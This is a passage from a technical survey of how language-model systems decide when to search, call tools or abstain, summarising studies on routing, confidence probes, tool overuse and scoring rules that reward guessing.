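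None of these gains comes from separating questions with a single answer from open-ended ones. To label the best path for a question, researchers have to mark each answer right or wrong, so they mostly use questions that have a reference answer. The summary questions in *RAGRouter-Bench* come closest to an exception, but even these are about a given set of documents.

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Query Routing for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, labelled questions that have no reference answer so that they could choose between the search engines Quark, Bing and Google. For each question, they wrote an answer from the top results of all three engines and used it as the standard. They then scored the answer from each engine alone by its similarity to the standard and by a language model's rating of how well it answered the question.

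This approach could extend routing to open-ended questions, but it assumes that more sources make a better answer. That was true on average across the test questions, where answers by the model Qwen2-max scored 2.19 for correctness with no search, 2.65 with the best single engine and 2.73 with all three. Choosing one engine therefore saves searches and lowers quality only slightly. On one of the five collections, however, Quark alone did slightly better than all three engines together. And since the standard always comes from a search, using it to decide whether an open-ended question needs one would bias the result.

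### Mistakes that a router can't see

A router in use runs only the path it chose. An unnecessary search at least adds a visible charge to the bill. But if the router wrongly skips the search for the birthday of Shannon's colleague, the model gives a plausible date, and the log records a fast, cheap answer. As Tang and colleagues point out, only running the other path would expose the mistake. The model's confidence score might help catch some of these mistakes, but it is also an estimate.

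A designer can partly solve this problem by running both retrieval and generation on a random sample of questions. With 10,000 questions a day, a 1% sample would give 100 pairs of answers, and counting the pairs that disagree would give a rough estimate of how often the choice matters. The count wouldn't show which answer was right, and sampling wouldn't improve the answers to the other 9,900 questions.

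Another response is to search first and decide afterwards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RealRoute*, designed a system for questions that need evidence from several sources:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones, and inserts earlier answers into later questions where necessary.
2. For each smaller question, it searches every source at once and pools the results.
3. A router names a preferred source, but this only gives that source a larger share of the passages.
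4. The model answers from the best passages and reports whether the evidence was sufficient. If it wasn't, the system tries again with a different mix.

If the router guesses wrong, the right source therefore supplies fewer of the passages but isn't excluded. Liu and colleagues compared RealRoute with a system that commits to one source before each search. With GPT-4o and two sources, RealRoute raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.3% to 53.7% and used 31% fewer prompt tokens. With three sources, accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 53.0%, and with four it stayed at 56.7%, while the prompts used over a third more tokens in both cases. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and 1.9 points, and RealRoute always used more tokens.

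This difference probably depends more on how easily the sources can be told apart than on how many there are. The two sources in the first test were both parts of Wikipedia, so it was hard to predict which one would contain a given fact. The other tests added collections on biomedicine and school science, which are much easier to tell apart. Searching everything seems to help most when the boundaries between sources are unclear. It also requires more searches, which the token counts don't include.

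RealRoute's check also has limits. The model judges whether the passages are sufficient, so it could misread one and wrongly accept them. Because the system always searches, it doesn't test whether the model could have answered alone, and it would run a search for Shannon's birthday every time.

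## Routing by what the model already knows

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) compare two questions. One asks for the name of the treaty that governs cross-border sales of conventional weapons, and the other asks which precious metal became 3,900 rupees cheaper per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. Both have a single answer, so routing by determinacy would send both to lookup. But the arms treaty is textbook knowledge, while the metal price comes from one day's market news, probably published after the models in the study had finished training.

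The main rival to determinacy is to look up only what the model can't answer unaided. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The model can answer well unaided | The model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Determinate** | Claude Shannon's birthday | The harbour official's birthday |
| **Open-ended** | How to organise a desk | How to settle a dispute over a hedge |

Both approaches send the question about the official's birthday to lookup and leave the one about the desk to the model. Routing by determinacy sends Shannon's birthday to lookup and leaves the hedge to the model, while routing by knowledge does the opposite. An unnecessary search for Shannon's birthday costs a few cents, but a wrong answer about the hedge could cost the reader a council fee. Routing by knowledge does better in both cases, as long as a system can tell which column a question belongs in.

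The column depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) run each question ten times without tools and count a tool as unnecessary only if the model is right every time. This test is strict, since a model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It also doesn't measure whether a tool would help, so the question about the harbour official's birthday would count as needing one even if no record of the date exists.

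The test requires answers that someone can mark right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to the bottom row. For a hedge dispute, no simple score measures whether a model has all the facts that good advice depends on. Nearly all the evidence on routing by knowledge therefore comes from determinate questions.

### Signals of what a model knows

A router has to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The easiest way is to ask the model, but the prompt's wording could matter. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses one prompt about whether the model needs help to answer the question and another about whether it knows the answer. A model biased toward answering yes would search too often with the first prompt and too rarely with the second.

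A system can use token probabilities to estimate whether the model has stored an answer, without relying on the model's self-report. If the model starts to write Shannon's year of birth and gives "1916" a probability of 0.98, it has probably stored the date. If a dozen years have similar probabilities, it probably hasn't. A system can also sample several answers and measure how much they agree, for example with semantic entropy, but this requires generating several answers before deciding whether to search.

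Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, estimate confidence before the model writes anything:

1. A prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately, and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No".
2. Instead of waiting for a reply, the system reads how probable "Yes" is compared with "No".
3. It repeats this reading at each layer of the model (a layer is one stage of its processing) and at several positions near the end of the prompt.
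4. It averages the readings, with the most weight on the last layer and the last position.

If $P_{n,l}$ is the probability of "Yes" at position $n$ and layer $l$, and $w_{n,l}$ is the weight of that reading, the score is

$$\text{Internal Confidence} = \sum_{n} \sum_{l} w_{n,l}\, P_{n,l}$$

On school maths problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 10 to 181 seconds for methods that evaluate a finished answer. The score's AUROC (the probability that a question the model can answer scores higher than one it can't) was 0.67. Semantic entropy reached 0.60, and the best answer-based method reached 0.69 but took 25 seconds.

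The speed is useful, but the score is a weak guide to any one question. Its AUROC, averaged over two sets of factual questions and the maths problems, ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 across models. It was also poorly calibrated in some cases. On TriviaQA, the Qwen model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues left out contentious questions with open, subjective answers.

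A probe uses the model's internal state more directly. It is a simple classifier trained to predict from that state whether the model will answer a question correctly. To collect the training data, a researcher runs the model without tools on questions with known answers, and records its internal state as it finishes reading each question and whether it then answers correctly. Like Internal Confidence, a probe requires access to the internal state, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't usually give.

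In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four signals on 2,250 tasks, using the small model Qwen3-4B. Each signal determined whether the model's reply began with a sentence about answering directly or one about needing a tool. The table shows the results at settings where the model averaged about half a tool call per task.

| Signal | Accuracy | Tool calls per task |
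|---|---|---|
| Probe | 84.8% | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 82.4% | 0.52 |
| Probability of "No" when asked if it can manage without tools | 81.4% | 0.50 |
| Probability of starting with a tool call | 78.4% | 0.45 |

The probe was the most accurate, but it was the only signal that had been trained, using 900 labelled tasks of the same kinds. Stated confidence gave the least control, because so many tasks received the same score that three of the five settings produced identical results.

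### Retrieving in the middle of an answer

A model's knowledge can also run out partway through an answer. Two systems from 2023, Self-RAG and FLARE, retrieve documents at that point. Voloshyn (2026) describes both in *L-RAG*. Self-RAG trains the model to output special markers to request documents and then judge their relevance. FLARE requires no training. When token probabilities fall below a threshold in some stretch of text, it retrieves documents and has the model rewrite that stretch. It repeats this until the probabilities are high enough across the whole answer.

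FLARE would suit the hedge question, because the model could write the general advice unaided and search only when it came to a height or a fee. But if the model gave a high probability to a false claim, such as that councils refund the fee, FLARE would not search and would miss the mistake.

L-RAG decides once, near the start of the answer, whether to retrieve. It gives the model a short summary of a document, lets it begin to answer, and calculates the entropy of its next-token probabilities. If the average entropy over the first few tokens is above a threshold, the system retrieves three passages and starts the answer again.

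Voloshyn tested this on 500 questions with Phi-2, a small model. With a threshold of 1.0, the system skipped 26% of retrievals and answered 76.0% of questions correctly, compared with 77.8% when it always retrieved. With a threshold of 0.5, it skipped only 8% and scored 78.2%. Entropy averaged 2.20 for wrong answers and 1.72 for right ones. Both averages are well above the thresholds, so the system probably retrieved for many questions that the model would have answered correctly from the summary.

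### Training a model to choose its source

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Routing RAG*, train the model to choose between its own knowledge and Wikipedia. When the model uses its own knowledge, it first writes out a passage of what it knows and then answers from that passage. The training labels come from the model's own results:

1. For each training question, the model writes five passages from memory, and a retriever finds five in Wikipedia.
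2. The system ranks all ten by how probable the correct answer becomes when the model reads each one.
3. The source of most of the top five becomes the preferred source for that question.
4. The model learns to output a marker for the preferred source, and then to answer from a passage.

When the system answers a question, it also finds the 30 most similar questions in its training set. It calculates the fraction of these for which Wikipedia worked better, multiplies that by the probability the model gives the Wikipedia marker, and retrieves if the product is above a threshold. For example, if Wikipedia worked better for 12 of the 30 and the model gives the marker a probability of 0.6, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is above a threshold of 0.2, so the system retrieves.

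Having the model write a passage of what it knows, rather than only answer directly, changes many of the labels. In four of the training collections, it switched the label from Wikipedia to the model's own knowledge for between 16% and 39% of questions.

Across three models, the system retrieved 29% less often than the strongest comparable method, and its accuracy was about 5% higher in relative terms. Much of the accuracy gain came from the training rather than the routing. With Llama 2, the comparable method averaged 59.7%, while the newly trained model scored 63.4% when it always retrieved and 64.8% when it chose whether to retrieve.

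The system retrieved for 96 to 99% of questions about obscure subjects but for only 5 to 46% of school science questions, depending on the model. Within each collection, however, it was poor at identifying questions where Wikipedia gave a better passage than the model could write. Its average AUROC was 0.570, while Self-RAG's was 0.497, no better than chance. It seems to have learned which kinds of question tend to need retrieval more than which particular facts the model lacks. Routing by whether a question has a definite answer could not have separated these kinds, since all the questions in the four collections have one.

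### Needless tool calls

When developers leave the choice to the model, it often calls tools that it doesn't need. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measure this with a tool overuse rate. If $\alpha$ is the share of questions the model gets right without tools, and $\beta$ is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway, the rate is

$$O = \alpha \beta$$

If a model can answer 800 of 1,000 questions without a tool but calls one on 600 of those 800, its overuse rate is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

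On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B made needless tool calls on 66.2% of problems and Mistral 7B on 30.3%. This gap overstates the difference in their judgement, because Mistral could solve only about half of the problems unaided, compared with 82% for Llama, and so had fewer opportunities for a needless call. By these figures, Mistral called a tool on roughly 60% of the problems it could solve unaided, and Llama on roughly 80%.

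To reduce tool overuse, Qian and colleagues trained the models on questions in which some steps require a tool and others don't, with a reason given for each choice. In one example, a person can recall that Tim Cook is associated with Apple but has to search for the company's newest chip. After training, the overuse rate on GSM8K fell to 37.8% for Llama and 15.8% for Mistral. On a harder set of maths problems, Llama's rate hardly changed, going from 35.6% to 35.2%.

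The training also reduced repeated searches. On questions that mixed stable facts with changing ones, Llama's tool calls fell from 2.05 to 1.05 per question, and its accuracy rose from 56% to 67%.

Newer models differ widely in how often they call a tool. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models a Python interpreter for GSM8K problems. On problems that a model could usually solve without it, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem, Gemini 3 averaged 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.98. On problems the model usually got wrong, the averages rose only to 0.20, 0.88 and 1.26, respectively.

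Across six such models, having the tool lowered average accuracy on the easy problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on the hard ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. Both changes are probably exaggerated. A problem counted as easy if the model got it right in at least half of eight attempts without the tool, and the same attempts served as the baseline. Some problems would have counted as easy through luck, and accuracy on those would tend to fall in any second test.

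To explain the needless calls, Zeng and colleagues estimated each model's unaided ability from 1,024 attempts at every problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. They call this an "epistemic illusion", meaning that the model misjudges what it knows.

### What rewarding the final answer teaches

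A model could call tools needlessly without misjudging anything if its training doesn't penalize calls. Many developers train models to use tools by rewarding only correct final answers. As Zeng and colleagues point out, even the smallest gain in accuracy then justifies a call.

Their remedy was to subtract 0.05 per tool call from the reward for a correct answer, which was otherwise 1. Wrong answers earned −1. The table applies this scheme to the earlier example of Shannon's birthday (95% right without a search, 97% with one) and a lesser-known colleague's (50% and 90%).

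| Question | No search | Search, no penalty | Search, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's birthday | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| The colleague's birthday | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The penalty changes the model's best strategy from searching for both to answering about Shannon directly and searching only for the colleague.

Real training runs moved in the same direction. Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on final answers alone, and its calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. After further training with the penalty, the model averaged 1.7 calls instead of 5.1 across three sets of maths problems, and its average accuracy was 50.8% instead of 51.9%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell by about 60% and accuracy rose slightly.

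This experiment supports the reward explanation better than the 1,024 attempts support the illusion explanation. Those attempts show that a model's tool calls don't match its ability, but a model that could judge its ability perfectly would behave the same way if nothing in training made it use that judgement. All of these tests used Python for mathematics, though. A web search can return false information, so needless searches could do more harm than needless calculations.

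### Models that search too little

Pathirage and Srijomkwan found the opposite mistake in a commercial product. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about widely known facts, and gave five models their makers' search tools. The search records for two of the models were unreliable.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions and on only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on just 39 of 191 news questions, although it was right on 38 of those 39. On 90 of the 152 where it didn't search, it chose the option that it lacked enough information, even though a search would have given it the answer.

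Even the two successful models may have relied partly on wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 well-known questions. Each model's score was the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it didn't search despite not knowing the answer. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with such a clue but only 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. They are therefore more likely to answer a question about last week's news from memory if it contains no such clue.

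Cheng and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models' decisions about whether to call a tool conflicted with the ten-attempt test on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of problems and failed to use it when needed on 3.5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 15.0% and 39.0%. Some of the missed calls may have been reasonable, because a problem counted as needing a tool if the model failed even one of ten attempts.

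These numbers are the main objection to letting a model route its own questions. If it misjudges a third of them, a crude rule based on the type of question might do no worse.

### Information that the model doesn't act on

The reply to this objection is that a model's behaviour can understate what its internal state contains. Sun and colleagues tested this with tasks that cover three kinds of situation:

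- **Can the model compute this?** Multiplying 235 by 48 is easy, but multiplying numbers in the trillions requires a calculator.
- **Does it know this?** The capital of France is easy, but the year of an invented event exists only in the tool's database.
- **Can it carry out the steps reliably?** The output of a one-line program is easy to predict, but following a program through 20 rounds is error-prone.

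Only the middle kind needs lookup, while the others need a calculator or a code interpreter. Even a perfect estimate of what the model can do unaided therefore isn't enough to choose the right tool.

By default, the models called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling six models that tools were expensive reduced calls by an average of 0.46 per task, but accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points because the models also skipped calls they needed. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked even worse for the two Llama models, which often described a tool call without making one.

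A probe could nevertheless predict from a model's internal state whether it would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues used the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or one about needing a tool, and the model continued from there. This saved 0.48 tool calls per task, about as many as the warning about cost did, and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

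That average combines very different results. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 83.1% to about 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, so a designer would have to test the method on each model.

It is also unclear how far the probe measures self-knowledge. The easy tasks used famous facts and small numbers, and the hard ones used invented facts and huge numbers, so the probe could do well by recognising strange names and long sums. A probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 for the original. Information about this particular model's failures therefore helped, but the probe trained on difficulty alone did nearly as well.

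On six collections of ordinary factual questions, the AUROC was lower, between 0.64 and 0.84. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, the method avoided 20% of searches and accuracy was almost unchanged. On Natural Questions, it avoided only 6%, and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%.

The reduction in searches was larger on questions that take several steps. On HotpotQA, searches fell from 802 to 404 and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. But telling the model that it had to use tools cut searches to 367, with accuracy still at 26.0%. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from fewer repeated searches rather than from identifying questions that needed no search.

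Cheng and colleagues suggest why a model might not act on this information. They trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Near the end of the model's processing, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in its internal state, and most mistaken choices arose in the step from the internal signal of need to the action. The probe for need was also less accurate on factual questions than on arithmetic.

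A test on a Tamil-language model was more direct because it changed the model's internal state. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an early version called a tool on 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none, and searched Wikipedia in response to "hi". A single pattern in its internal state separated prompts that needed a tool from prompts that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.998. Subtracting that pattern while the model wrote reduced the needless calls to 126 and preserved all 19 needed calls. A random change of the same size had no effect. So the pattern influenced the model's choice, but most of the needless calls remained even though the pattern separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly.

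### When a model chooses not to search

Mathematics is a useful test of whether a model's choice to search is informative, because retrieved text rarely helps much with math problems. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) let Llama 3.1 8B search a collection of mathematical texts whenever it detected a gap in its knowledge. It searched on 7.0% of GSM8K problems and 38.8% of the harder MATH-500 problems. Within MATH-500, the rate rose from 14.0% at the easiest of five levels to 60.4% at the hardest.

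The table compares this with the same model reasoning without any retrieval, and with a version that always received retrieved text before it began.

| Problems | No retrieval | Always retrieve | Model chooses | Model chooses, only problems without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% | 63.7% |

The last column covers only the problems that the model chose to answer without searching, which were easier on average, while the other columns cover every problem. Shakya and colleagues emphasise that the model did best when it chose not to search, but a fair comparison would need the no-retrieval score on those same easier problems.

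The gain on MATH-500 from 44.2% to 50.6% doesn't have this flaw, but it is hard to attribute to the retrieved text, because retrieval helped on 25 problems and hurt on 25. The two versions also had different instructions, so some of the gain may have come from the prompt's wording.

A search can still supply a missing step. In one problem, the model had to factorise an expression containing $x^4 + 4$. Without retrieval, it assumed that this part could not be split any further and got the wrong answer. When it had the option to search, it looked up the identity

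$$x^4 + 4 = (x^2 + 2x + 2)(x^2 - 2x + 2)$$

and solved the problem.

The model's choice of whether to search can also be useful when searching doesn't help. The reported figures imply that it solved about 30% of the MATH-500 problems on which it searched, compared with 63.7% of the rest. A system could therefore treat a search request as a warning that the model may fail, and pass the problem to a stronger model or a calculator instead of a search engine.

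## Abstaining when no route gives a reliable answer

The model may never have stored the harbour official's birthday, a search may find no record of it, and no calculation can supply it. The rule's fourth premise is that the system will abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will stay unanswerable however well a model searches or reasons. A system therefore needs a way to decide when its best answer isn't good enough to give, and the model has to act on that decision.

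### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident.

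With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in each test question, as some human exams do. The *Nature* version of their paper uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns $t$.

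The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect the harm it would cause. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Suppose a search for the harbour official finds only an amateur family tree, and its date has a 60% chance of being right. A correct date earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong date loses 1 point, giving the date earns 0.2 points on average. If a wrong date loses 3 points, giving it loses 0.6 on average, so the system should abstain even though the evidence is the same.

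### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, which scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. A model that knows nothing about 365 people's birthdays would get one right on average by guessing, and none by abstaining. Adding search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

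Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users, and its grading instructions may lead them to score "I don't know" lower than a reply with factual errors.

The table shows how much the scoring matters for two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The prompt contained no scoring rule. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3 to the same results.

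| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 | −0.46 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead came from guessing. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. With either penalty, both models score below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would score higher.

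Judging models by accuracy alone can also discourage developers from making them abstain when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

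### Calibration and coverage

A confidence threshold works only if confidence matches the chance of being right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

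Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which half are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model reliable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence for every answer is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. That decision requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

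Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what GPT-5 mini gains in return on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects by Mallen and colleagues. The I-CALM prompt asks the model for its confidence and tells it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4. It also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table converts the reported rates into results per 1,000 questions. The last row keeps only the answers with the highest stated confidence, as many as the model gave with I-CALM.

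| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 453 | 517 | 30 | −64 | −1,098 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 226 | 64 | 710 | 162 | 34 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 164 | −236 |
| Confidence cut-off | 382 | 182 | 436 | 200 | −164 |

The best method depends on the scoring rule. Giving no instructions produces the most correct answers, the cut-off does best with a penalty of 1, and simply permitting the model to abstain does best with a penalty of 3. But permission has unpredictable effects, and the same instruction led Llama 3 8B to answer only 0.2% of the questions.

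To find out whether the models abstained on the right questions, Zong and colleagues made them guess after each abstention. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Compared with the cut-off, the prompt separated the two groups much better for Llama 3 8B, slightly better for a Gemini model and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini.

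### Whether models follow the stated rule

Under I-CALM's payoffs, answering has a higher expected value than abstaining only if $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, which means the model's confidence $p$ must be above 70%. Only about 65% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, so it must have answered many questions on which its chance of being right was below 70%.

More extreme payoffs make the failure clearer. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When they offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, it should have stopped answering, but it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had.

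*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests Kalai and colleagues' proposed rule on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%.

The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should increase abstention or leave it unchanged. Some decisions were inconsistent, with a model declining a question at one threshold but answering it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, this happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst version.

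The models might not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon gave them the probability. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46 on this test. But when it had to estimate for itself how likely its answers were to be correct, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

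A designer can apply the threshold in code instead of relying on the model to do it. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert that estimate into a realistic probability, and had ordinary code compare the probability with the threshold. This system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line alone, the models answered 7 to 9% of questions at every threshold.

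This method needs known answers to questions like the ones users will ask. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered too many questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had always abstained.

Moon's models are small, and the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but they remained too confident. Without the remedy of comparing two answers, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

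### Confidence as a cause of abstention

These failures could mean that models have no internal signal of confidence or that they don't use it well. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that such a signal exists and affects what models do. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones and estimated GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they rescaled them using 1,000 separate questions, which reduced the calibration error to 0.046. The rescaled confidence was a much better predictor of which questions GPT-4o would decline than question difficulty was.

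To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal state of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its state on questions where it was confident and on questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference as the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest subtraction and 7.0% with the strongest addition.

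A model can act on its confidence and still abstain poorly. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of only about five points. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. The prompt was partly responsible for how often it declined, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

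GPT-4o also abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but it was too cautious. With 80% confidence and a threshold of about 46%, it should have answered, but it was equally likely to abstain. Gemma barely adjusted to the stated threshold until the researchers reworded the prompt. These results fit Moon's if a number in the prompt gives only loose control over a model's cut-off, and almost none in small models.

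### Training models to abstain

Training could change the cut-off more reliably than a prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, train a model that answers from retrieved documents. It makes several attempts at each question, and the training rewards each one:

- A right answer given with confidence $c$ earns $1 - 0.5(1-c)^2$.
- A wrong answer earns $-1 - 0.5c^2$, so a wrong answer costs 1.41 at 90% confidence and 1.02 at 20%.
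- The reward for abstaining depends on the other attempts. If one of six answers was right, abstaining earns 0.44. If five of six were right, abstaining costs 0.44.

On average across two models and three question sets, calibration error fell by 30.8% and a larger share of the models' answers were right. However, the training builds in a single reliability threshold, 50% by default, and the finished model has no explicit setting for questions where a mistake would be unusually harmful.

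Moon tried to train a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, it correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, where they had previously answered very few.

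### Searching for answers that don't exist

A system that searches may find something that looks like an answer even when there isn't one. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots stopped declining altogether after they gained web search, though other things also changed that year. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, made a controlled comparison. Their benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for length and subject so that a model couldn't easily tell them apart by their style. The unanswerable questions are of three kinds:

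- **Unknown answer:** "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" A matching answerable question asks where the last World Cup took place.
- **False premise:** "How many eggs do tigers lay?" The match asks how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.
- **Missing context:** "What is the capital of Georgia?" The match specifies the country.

Nine models answered the questions without search, and again with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question. The table gives the average percentage of answerable questions they got right and the average percentage of unanswerable questions on which they abstained.

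| Kind of question | Right answers, no search | Right answers, search | Correct abstentions, no search | Correct abstentions, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Missing context | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |
| Overall | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 |

Search improved the answers and worsened abstention for all three kinds. Most of the overall drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight models, the average abstention rate fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, while the share of right answers rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. If every question counts equally, search does better on average across all nine models unless about two thirds or more of users' questions are unanswerable.

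More worryingly, the models failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions, with or without search. The low scores for missing context may partly reflect the marking. Xie and colleagues count a request for clarification as abstaining. But if a question asks for the capital of Georgia, a reply that gives Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state would help the person who asked, and the judge might still have marked it as a failure because it gives two answers.

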